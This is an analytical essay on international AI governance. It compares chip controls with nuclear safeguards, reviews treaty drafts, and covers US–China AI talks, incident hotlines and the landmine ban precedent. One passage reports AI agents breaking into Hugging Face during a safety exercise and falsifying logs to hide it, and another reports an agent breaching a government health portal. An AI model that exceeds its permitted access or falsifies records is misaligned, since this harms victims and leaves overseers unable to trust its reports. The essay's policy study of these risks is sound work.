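Many proposals assume that governments can control AI chips as they control fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. A state cannot build a bomb without this material, even if its scientists know the physics. Hatz writes that Girish Sastry and colleagues developed this approach for chips in 2024 and acknowledged two limits. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and nuclear technology has no equivalent to publishing a trained model that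 anyone can copy.

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Needs large, specialised plants | TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies |
| Peaceful demand | Power stations, research and medicine | Nearly all commercial AI |
| Finding a hidden stock | Radiation helps at close range | Big data centres show up through their size and power use, but a hundred chips may not |
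| Useful life | Plutonium lasts for thousands of years | Usually a few years |
| Amount that matters | Changes little over time | Shrinks as training methods improve |
| Signs of misuse | Enriching uranium changes it in ways inspectors can measure | A chip is the same after a forbidden calculation as after a permitted one |
| If the product escapes | A thief has one bomb | A thief can copy the model without limit |

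A few companies make AI chips, as with nuclear material, so inspectors can use part of the nuclear system by recording each chip where it is made and following it to a declared site. Chips are even easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects with serial numbers. A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose track of 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. A chip registry need not have this kind of error.

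Monitoring of chips would need to be nearly complete. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the proposed cap of 10²⁴ calculations. If smugglers diverted 1,000 chips out of 100,000 and could run them together as efficiently, they would reach it in about 12 days. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, then after two years the 16 chips that anyone may keep without monitoring could train a model as capable as one trained at the cap today, in under three months.

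Because chips have a short life, hidden stockpiles are slightly less of a problem for an AI treaty than for a nuclear one. A state that hid plutonium in 1990 still has it, but chips hidden today will be slow or broken within a decade. This advantage disappears if better training methods let the old chips do more.

Nuclear-style inspections would also reveal less about AI chips than they do about uranium. When IAEA inspectors confirm that all the uranium is where it should be and no more enriched than the state declared, they have learned most of what they want to know. An inspector who finds every chip in its rack knows only that nobody has moved it. The draft therefore needs a second system to monitor what the chips do, and Scher and colleagues say research on this is at an early stage. One promising method they mention is connecting chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training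 a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. Developers might find a way to train over slow connections, and the draft restricts research on that too.

The lesson that still applies is to register chips at the factory and track them from there. This depends on chip production remaining concentrated. A similar assumption about uranium proved wrong after 1946, and China is already developing its own chip industry.

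### How to enforce

The MIRI draft starts with familiar penalties such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a party could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, against a state that was trying to build superintelligence. The other parties would promise not to treat these actions as aggression.

Scher and colleagues support this with the sanctions and cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors. These cases show that strong states will use force against weaker ones to stop a weapons programme. They provide very little evidence about whether China would tolerate an American strike on a data centre near Shanghai, or whether the United States would tolerate a Chinese strike on an American one. A drafter should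 also mention the harm to inspections in Iraq, where the inspectors left just before the bombing and none were allowed back in for nearly four years.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have adapted nuclear deterrence to the same problem. They describe a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each great power holds back from seeking dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. If nuclear deterrence worked, it was partly because neither side could miss a missile attack, whereas a government might easily miss a rival's decisive training run or mistake an ordinary run for a decisive one.

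*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes much weaker enforcement, in which great powers would face few material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. This seems more realistic for an agreement between the United States and China than mutual consent to air strikes, but it also means the agreement would have to remain attractive to both.

### How to end the agreement

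Most arms control treaties are meant to last, but most proposed limits on AI are meant to end once developers know how to proceed safely. Finke looked at eight earlier cases and found none that set out criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly cover how a single state can leave.

| Agreement | Terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | In force until at least the end of 1936, with two years' notice | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
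| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a decision on extension; a state may leave over "extraordinary events" | Extended indefinitely in 1995; North Korea announced its exit in 2003, which many states do not recognise |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited, with a similar exit clause | The United States left in 2002 |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, with possible extensions | Expired in 2009 |
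| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited; 12 months' notice, and no exit during an armed conflict | Nobody has left, but no nuclear-armed state has joined |

History therefore offers little help with the question AI negotiators would care about most, which is how to tell when it is safe to relax the limits. Finke compares several possible tests. A fixed date is easy to verify but is unrelated to safety, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. A requirement that AI causes no serious incidents is also simple, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage one. A panel of experts could judge the actual danger, but governments might not trust it or share its priorities. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, such as a research field with years of success in controlling AI, but leave the details open and think a halt might last decades.

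Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments promised to study the problem. They first agreed on cuts two years later, in the Montreal Protocol.

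The ozone treaties give Finke's proposal only limited support, because he reverses their order. Under the Vienna Convention, governments lost almost nothing while they waited for the science. Under his agreement, they would give up the profits of new AI from the first day, and the country most eager to resume development could refuse every proposed condition until the five years ran out. If the agreement instead continued until the parties agreed to change it, the most cautious country could block any change. Negotiators would have to choose between these risks without guidance from the ozone treaties.

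Finke also lets a state withdraw with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. This would let a party respond in time if a country outside the agreement began to catch up, but its partners would also get only four months' warning. The naval powers had two years' notice, and battleships took longer than that to build. Even so, Japan was designing a ship far above the treaty's limits before it expired, and began building the ship in 1937.

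### Whether agreements have to wait for incentives

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues from the Washington Naval Treaty that most drafting of AI treaties is premature. The victors of the First World War kept racing to build warships for years after the war, although they had good reasons to stop. They signed the treaty in 1922 only because Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for a larger fleet.

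Leicht sees no such shift for AI. Washington can get most of what it wants on AI without other countries, both great powers guard their models as secrets, and smaller countries have little leverage. Governments would also change their minds during the talks. The European Union's AI Act began as technical consumer regulation, but the Act nearly failed when AI became politically important and heads of government reopened what officials had settled. Leicht expects leaders to make narrow agreements in a hurry after something goes wrong. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is at least as narrow as he predicted.

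Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, largely agrees. He notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war, and that governments discussing AI at a UN summit in 2024 had little interest in a new institution and even less money for one. A crisis is not enough, though, since the Baruch Plan came within a year of Hiroshima and still failed.

The history of the naval treaty supports Leicht on timing, but it also shows the value of preparation. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference with a plan that named the ships each country should scrap. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams, so Hughes knew that Japan would accept six tons of battleship for every ten American tons, although its delegates were demanding seven. Changed interests had created a range of terms that the countries could accept,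 and the Americans got favorable terms within that range because they had a detailed proposal and unusually good information.

Scher and colleagues reply similarly, accepting that no government will sign their draft now but saying that leaders will need something ready when they become alarmed. They also think waiting makes control harder, because chips spread, training methods improve and governments may build secret sites. Leicht is relying on smaller shocks to come first, since an agreement would come too late if the first real shock were an AI that nobody could stop.

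The two sides disagree more about what to prepare than about whether to prepare. Leicht wants short, separate measures that tired leaders could adopt late at night without accepting a whole system. The MIRI draft sets out a whole system, although MIRI expects governments to split it among several agreements and adopt it in stages. Some parts would work alone, such as a register of large data centres or protection for whistleblowers, but the cap on training needs the chip monitoring and the research limits.

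### Failures the drafts leave out

In their notes on limits, verification and enforcement, Scher and colleagues rely mostly on agreements that took effect. They cite the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and START II, neither of which entered into force, only as examples of wording or of how to divide responsibility. Their precedents don't include the Baruch Plan or the biological weapons protocol. All eight of Finke's cases took effect. The same bias toward agreements that took effect is found in samples of treaties, but it matters more here because a drafter is choosing what to copy.

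The Baruch Plan would have drawn attention to a problem of fairness. Hatz reports that Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues concluded from it that rivals will reject a plan that preserves one country's technological lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would cost the United States its lead in AI. But their draft also restricts research into better chipmaking and requires both Washington and Beijing to approve any sale of chipmaking machines. China could neither buy the best machines without American consent nor freely develop its own. Chinese negotiators might well see this as a demand to accept a permanent disadvantage before receiving anything, which is how Soviet negotiators saw the uranium survey.

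The biological weapons protocol is probably a closer parallel to AI than most of the nuclear cases, because a chip can switch between permitted and forbidden work as easily as a fermenter can. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would require an AI company to show officials all its code and training data before any run above 10²² calculations, and to wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site. The draft includes rules against copying the data, but the biological weapons protocol also had rules to protect secrets, and the United States still rejected it in 2001.

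## United States–China talks on AI from 2023 to 2026

No government has negotiated from these drafts, but American and Chinese officials have talked about AI on and off since 2023. Their first attempt stopped after one meeting. The second, which began in 2026 with different people and a narrower agenda, has produced a small agreement. The second attempt may have gone further because officials learned from the first, but AI also changed a great deal between the two.

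### Woodside and Geneva

In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of AI. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious about setting up an emergency line. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the American delegation had arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese officials treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to American export controls.

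The Chinese foreign ministry gave a different account, saying in a statement afterwards that the two sides had explained their views on AI's risks and how to govern them. It called the exchange in-depth, professional and constructive. The ministry wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for global rules, and said Chinese officials had set out their country's firm position on American restrictions against China's AI industry.

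Both accounts therefore confirm that the Chinese side raised export controls. The American attendees saw this as a change of subject, but Beijing presumably considered limits on which countries can buy the best chips to be part of governing AI. American officials had told reporters before the meeting that their technology controls were not open to negotiation, so each side had come to discuss something the other did not want to talk about.

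Both accounts are imperfect evidence. The American criticism came two years after the talks, which the White House had called candid and constructive at the time. The Chinese statement was prompt, but it was a public document written to defend a position. A proper review would need a frank account from someone in the Chinese delegation, and none seems to be public.

The Americans also disagree about why the Chinese officials showed so little interest in runaway AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He also thinks Chinese leaders cared more about using AI across the economy than about building a machine that could match people at every task, so the risk of losing control of one seemed remote. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva,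 doubts that they were so uninterested. He says Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and leaders of China's top laboratories have complained of having too little computing power.

If the Chinese officials did not believe in the risk, better evidence or an accident might change their minds. If they were bargaining, evidence alone would achieve little, and Washington would have to offer something on chips or accept a smaller agreement.

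### One sentence on nuclear weapons

In August 2024 the two governments said they would hold a second round of AI talks at a suitable time. That round did not happen before Biden left office. But when he and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Los Angeles Times describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is broader than what the leaders said. Under their narrower promise to leave the launch decision to a person, an army could still use AI to search radar data for incoming missiles. The United States had already adopted that promise as policy in 2022, and China had no known plan to let a computer decide. Neither had to give anything up, so there was a range of terms that both could accept.

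Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI. During the transition he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they did not seem very interested. His advice did reach the new officials, whereas lessons are often lost when officials change jobs.

### From Mythos to the incident channel

Interest in talks returned in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic, an American AI company, withheld its new model Mythos from the public because hackers could have used it to break into computer systems. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that, before Trump visited Beijing in May, alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Many people still expected little. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said almost no American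 policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI.

The two presidents nevertheless agreed in Beijing to open a government dialogue on AI, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", partly to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors.

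That summer, officials could point to cases of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, getting out of control. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

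On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. They talked for about eight hours, mostly about trade. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that rise to "a national security level". Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them.

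China did not respond publicly to the proposal. Li Chenggang, its trade negotiator, called the talks "not bad". Xinhua, the official news agency, reported only that the teams had discussed AI-related issues, in a short item that China Daily ran as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A person involved on the Chinese side told 玉渊谭天 that time had been very short and the two governments would take up specific problems in November.

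Less than a week later, Xi accepted the idea at a summit in Washington. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They set the next exchange for November. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling the talks the China–US AI Dialogue.

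### A speech, a chip rule and a summit

Bessent said at a dinner in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). At the same dinner, Chinese ambassador Xie Feng asked both countries to put cooperation first and manage their differences (ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*, 2026).

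Two days later, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, which the earlier rules on direct sales had not prevented. The next day Beijing said it would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Bessent's department had helped draft the new restrictions. He was therefore partly responsible for a rule that threatened the AI talks he was leading.

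Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's account in the Global Times (2026). The Chinese government did not mention chips in its summary of the meeting.

The White House had not published its own summary when the first reports appeared, and no later one seems to be public, so the American account comes mainly from what Bessent and Trump said the next day. Bessent gave CNBC two different rules when describing the presidents' understanding on military AI: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The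 first rule would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might allow one in a small operation. An army could also claim to follow either rule by having an officer approve an operation once and leaving every later strike to software, a gap that Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out.

Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons but is much less well documented. The White House published the nuclear understanding in writing. Neither government included the military understanding in any written statement after the Shenzhen talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned only human control in general.

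Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). In Shenzhen he had said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes him as also saying at the press conference, "Whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told the newspaper that Washington seems to want both countries to manage the risks while the United States keeps its lead. If Beijing reads American policy that way, it has good reason to accept a warning line and refuse limits on what its laboratories may build.

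### The missing November session

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were discussing the agenda and attendees, but neither government seems to have published an account of the session by early December. In a Caixin column on 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

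The officials may have met quietly or postponed the session, perhaps because of the chip rule. They may also have counted the discussion in Shenzhen as the November exchange. Before the summit, VOA had expected the next round to take place around or during it. Whether officials held a separate session matters because a leaders' conversation over lunch could not have settled which incidents a government must report.

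On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published essays urging more caution in AI development. Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong that week rejected the idea of slowing down but supported working with the United States on safety, as reported in DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University told the forum that AI systems had already begun helping to improve themselves. Chinese officials in Geneva had treated risks of this kind as theoretical, by the American account. Xue is a scholar and does not speak for his government, but his remark suggests that at least some influential people in China now take such risks seriously.

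Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They will probably spend much of that meeting on trade, since their tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027. Democrats plan to press for stricter chip controls in the new Congress, which also meets in January.

### Whether anyone applied a lesson from Geneva

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Risks of advanced AI, and how each country governs it | Warnings of serious incidents, testing before release, human control |
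| Delegations | White House and State Department officials met Chinese foreign ministry and economic planning officials | Treasury and trade officials met a vice-premier and trade officials |
| Chip controls | The Chinese side raised them in the AI talks | The American side kept them out of the talks, then tightened them |
| Leaders | Approved the talks six months before Geneva and returned to AI six months after it | Discussed AI at three meetings |
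| Product | Nothing from Geneva, then one sentence on nuclear weapons | An agreement to set up an incident channel, and a spoken understanding on military AI |

These changes count as applied lessons only if they pass the three-part test. The main rival explanation is that Mythos and the summer's incidents would have brought the two governments together regardless of what they remembered about 2024.

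Keeping chips out of the AI talks looks most like a lesson from the 2024 dialogue. In May, Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, compared that dialogue with the planned one and told AFP, in a report carried by TAG24, that leaving chip exports and other thorny issues for separate meetings might create a better atmosphere. Four months later, Greer said the New York talks had excluded chip controls.

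However, American officials had also refused to negotiate over the controls in 2024, and this position suited them whether or not they remembered Geneva. In September, unlike in 2024, the Chinese side apparently held the AI discussion anyway. Sun had also suggested moving the chip dispute to another meeting rather than refusing to discuss it. If Chinese officials cannot negotiate over chips anywhere else, they will be tempted to bring the subject back into the AI talks.

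The November rule tested this arrangement, and Xi did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting. That is encouraging, but he had other reasons not to. He was hosting the summit, and Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, thinks Beijing sees Trump as its best hope of preventing further controls.

Biden's officials had already discussed a telephone line with Xi at Woodside, before the Geneva talks failed, so the idea did not come from studying that failure. The narrower agenda would still have been a sensible response to Geneva, because a practical proposal such as a telephone line makes sense if the other side thinks runaway AI is an academic concern.

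The timing also favours the rival explanation. Trump's team had Sullivan's advice from the start of 2025 and did little with it for more than a year, but showed interest within weeks of learning about Mythos. If the advice had been enough, the talks should have resumed sooner. The OpenAI incidents happened after the May agreement, so they cannot explain it, but they probably helped turn a vague dialogue into a system for reporting incidents.

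Putting the Treasury in charge fits the wider relationship, since Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng were already running the trade talks. Nobody seems to have cited the Geneva talks as a reason for the choice. It may have helped, because a vice-premier can settle more than the foreign ministry official who led the Chinese side in Geneva. But it also ties the AI dialogue to the trade truce, so officials could easily drop AI from the agenda if a tariff deadline were close.

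Trade is also a major reason the presidents are meeting more often. Sun told The Straits Times that such summits are valuable when they build institutions so that presidents don't have to step into every dispute. By that standard, the talks have not yet achieved much, because the channel and the military understanding still depend on statements by the two presidents and a treasury secretary.

The best candidate for a lesson applied on the Chinese side is the proposal to agree first on how to classify risks. 玉渊谭天 put this first among the subjects for November and argued that the two governments could not coordinate if they disagreed about what a major risk was. This disagreement had hampered the Geneva talks. But 玉渊谭天 does not mention Geneva, and officials might want to define their terms first in any new dialogue, so the proposal may not be a response to the earlier talks.

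None of these changes clearly passes the test on the public evidence. American or Chinese negotiating instructions might change that conclusion, but they may stay secret for decades. It seems more likely that new AI capabilities made both governments want to talk, and that any memory of Geneva affected only how they arranged the talks.

### What the incident channel still lacks

The two governments have still not publicly settled definitions, deadlines or staffing, or said what happens after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

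A government must know about an AI incident before it can tell the other government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would need rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments could then agree on when to share these reports, and would probably need technical staff to run the system.

A hypothetical example shows why the domestic rules matter. Suppose a company notices 75% of its serious incidents and reports 80% of those, and the government passes on 80% of the reports. The other side would hear about only 48% of the incidents (0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8), even if the telephone line worked perfectly and every call was answered.

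Companies may also notice too late that their AI has attacked someone. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The attack had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, Beijing might have known about the attack for days before Washington had anything to report. The channel should therefore let a government ask whether the other side's AI is responsible for an attack, as well as send a warning.

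Both countries have some incident-reporting rules to build on. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. The law sets a shorter deadline when lives are in immediate danger, but 15 days is far too slow for a warning between governments. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that his state could build trust with China while federal cooperation moved slowly, though a state senator could not bind the Treasury. In China, computer network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke, head of a Chinese institute on AI strategy, proposed mandatory AI incident reports similar to those in civil aviation.

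It is also difficult to decide how serious an incident must be before one side has to warn the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington research institute, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A warning at that point might come too late to prevent the damage. With a lower threshold, warnings would come earlier, but companies and officials would have to reveal more about their models and their mistakes. Governments faced a similar choice after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which the Soviet Union did not announce until radiation had reached Sweden. They agreed to notify each other of radioactive releases that might matter for another country's safety, but set no numerical threshold. This allowed states to sign quickly but left each of them to judge whether its own accidents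 qualified.

The government receiving a warning also has to believe it. An attacker has an incentive to claim that a deliberate cyberattack was an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The sender could share the AI agent's logs or shut the agent down while the other side watched. But logs might expose a company's methods or a weakness in its defences, a difficulty that inspectors have also met in arms control. Triolo thinks the channel's survival may depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

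Melanie Sisson of Brookings would separate accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI. The distinction makes sense because the sender of a warning wants to explain an accident but would normally hide an attack. The two governments could start with accidents and leave attacks to their existing diplomatic and military lines.

### The record of earlier hotlines

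The existing hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. The two countries agreed in 1998 to set up a direct line between their presidents. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in May 1999, President Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin, who did not speak to him for about a week. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing who would talk to them.

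The two defence ministries added their own telephone link in 2008. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. The Chinese ministry refused and later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

These refusals were political decisions, so better equipment would not have prevented them. American officials usually see a crisis line as a safety device that should work whatever caused the crisis. Chinese officials have often worried that such lines make it less risky for American forces to operate close to China. Chinese officials may also need time to get approval from senior leaders before they say anything.

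China has also suspended regular contacts to show displeasure. It cancelled several military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restore them, and the same meeting led to the Geneva talks on AI. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. A chip rule or an arms sale could likewise lead China to suspend the AI channel, perhaps at a time when it was needed.

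The lines have sometimes worked. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, reached his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and again in January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Beijing feared an attack at the time, so it had good reason to want that assurance.

The record may be a little less discouraging for AI. In 1999 and 2023, Americans wanted to talk about something they had just done, and Chinese leaders were too angry, or wanted to seem too angry, to answer. But if an American AI agent were loose in a Chinese power grid, Beijing would urgently want to know how to stop it, so it would probably answer the phone.

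Whether the responsible government would call is a harder question. To warn its rival, it would have to admit that a domestic company had lost control of a system, and it might also reveal what that system could do. The old hotlines provide little evidence about this because their hardest tests came after incidents both sides already knew about.

Routine use could help with both problems. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open centres that exchange notices required by arms control treaties, such as advance warning of missile tests. Officials got used to sending and receiving messages when nothing was wrong. American and Chinese officials could begin with incidents that are already public, including the Hugging Face incident, and discuss when each side would have told the other. They would learn fairly quickly whether they mean the same thing by "incident", without having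 to wait for a new one.

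## Autonomous weapons talks and the landmine precedent

Talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva need the consent of all 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which governments add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. In 1996, the consensus rule led to weak limits on landmines. Governments that wanted a ban then negotiated one outside the CCW and signed it 19 months later. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have cited this example for years, but no group of governments has yet followed it.

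### Lasers and landmines at the same conference

In autumn 1995 the CCW's parties met in Vienna to discuss blinding lasers and landmines. They banned the lasers within three weeks but could not agree on the mines.

The laser protocol forbids weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to dazzle, measure distances or guide bombs, even if this accidentally blinds someone. Sweden and the Red Cross had pressed for a ban since the 1980s. The Pentagon had been developing lasers that could damage eyes, and it did not accept a ban on deliberate blinding until September 1995. A Chinese company was already advertising a portable model, but hardly any army had planned its defences around such a weapon, so governments gave up very little by banning it.

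Dozens of armies relied on anti-personnel mines, which are cheap and slow down an attacker. The parties needed two more sessions to agree on new rules, which they adopted in May 1996. The rules let armies keep laying ordinary mines inside fenced and guarded areas and use self-destructing mines elsewhere. Up to 10% of the self-destructing mines could fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup had to ensure that no more than one in a thousand still worked after 120 days. An army that scattered a million of them could therefore legally leave 100,000 live mines after a month and 1,000 after four months. Governments could also postpone meeting the technical requirements until the end of 2007.

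The same delegates negotiated on both weapons under the same consensus rule, so the rule alone can't explain the weak result on mines. Under that rule, states can ban a weapon only if no party is determined to keep it.

### Canada's way around the rule

As the mine talks closed, Canada invited governments that wanted a full ban to meet in Ottawa that October, and fifty came as full participants. Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, surprised most of them at the end of the meeting by inviting them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that did not yet exist. Austria wrote the first draft of the treaty.

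Governments negotiated the final text of the landmine ban treaty in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, and permission to keep the anti-personnel mines that protected its anti-tank mines. The other delegations refused, and President Clinton did not sign. In December, 122 governments signed the treaty. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out.

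Canada's decision comes close to meeting all three conditions for an applied lesson. Its diplomats reacted directly to the failure in Geneva and changed the decision rule and the list of participants. Some interests did change in the meantime, as the 1997 elections in Britain and France brought in governments that were keener on a ban, and the campaign had won over much of the public. But the United States, Russia and China still objected, and any of them could have blocked the treaty under consensus, so more support would not have been enough without the change of procedure.

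The talks that stayed in the CCW fared worse. In a statement to the CCW's 2021 review conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the parties had again failed to agree on action against mines other than anti-personnel ones, such as anti-vehicle mines.

### What the ban achieved, and who has left

The mine ban took effect in March 1999. Its members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and about 30 have finished clearing their land. The number of countries that make anti-personnel mines has fallen from more than 50 to about a dozen, and the legal trade has nearly ended. According to the Landmine Monitor, the campaign's yearly survey, recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013.

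Casualties have risen since then, to more than 6,000 in 2024. Armies outside the treaty and armed groups that make their own mines caused many of them. Russia has mined large areas of Ukraine since 2022. In November 2024 the United States, which had hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, agreed to supply some to Ukraine, although Ukraine belonged to the treaty.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, and their governments argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that Russia was using freely. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. A state at war can give notice that it is leaving, but its withdrawal takes effect only when the war ends.

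Finland joined the landmine ban only in 2012, after years of reluctance, and destroyed about a million mines that its army had wanted to keep. But when the threat of invasion grew, it needed to give only six months' notice to leave. The ban seems to have overcome moderate military objections in peacetime but not the fear of invasion. About 160 states still remain in it.

### From expert meetings to a mandate

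The CCW's parties first took up autonomous weapons in 2013. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017, and the parties have slowly expanded its mandate since then.

| Decision | The experts' task |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss questions that the technology raises |
| 2021 | Consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
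| 2023 | Formulate by consensus the elements of an instrument, leaving its legal nature open |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus within two years, and recommend its legal nature |

The wording for 2021 and 2023 comes from documents published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2022) and UNODA (2025). The verb "elaborate", which campaigners criticised in November 2026, was already in the 2021 mandate, but the experts then had to elaborate "possible measures" and must now elaborate an instrument. This change is real progress, though it took five years.

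The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's presentation in a UN transcript. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirms that armies need human judgement and control to comply with the law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that by then Russia, the United States and others had removed text on the design and development of weapons, on ethics, and on whether a system is predictable, reliable and explainable. RBC-Ukraine adds that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

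The ICRC argued in August that the draft elements were already a strong enough basis for negotiating a binding treaty. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. That was a majority, but the CCW makes decisions by consensus.

### The Seventh Review Conference

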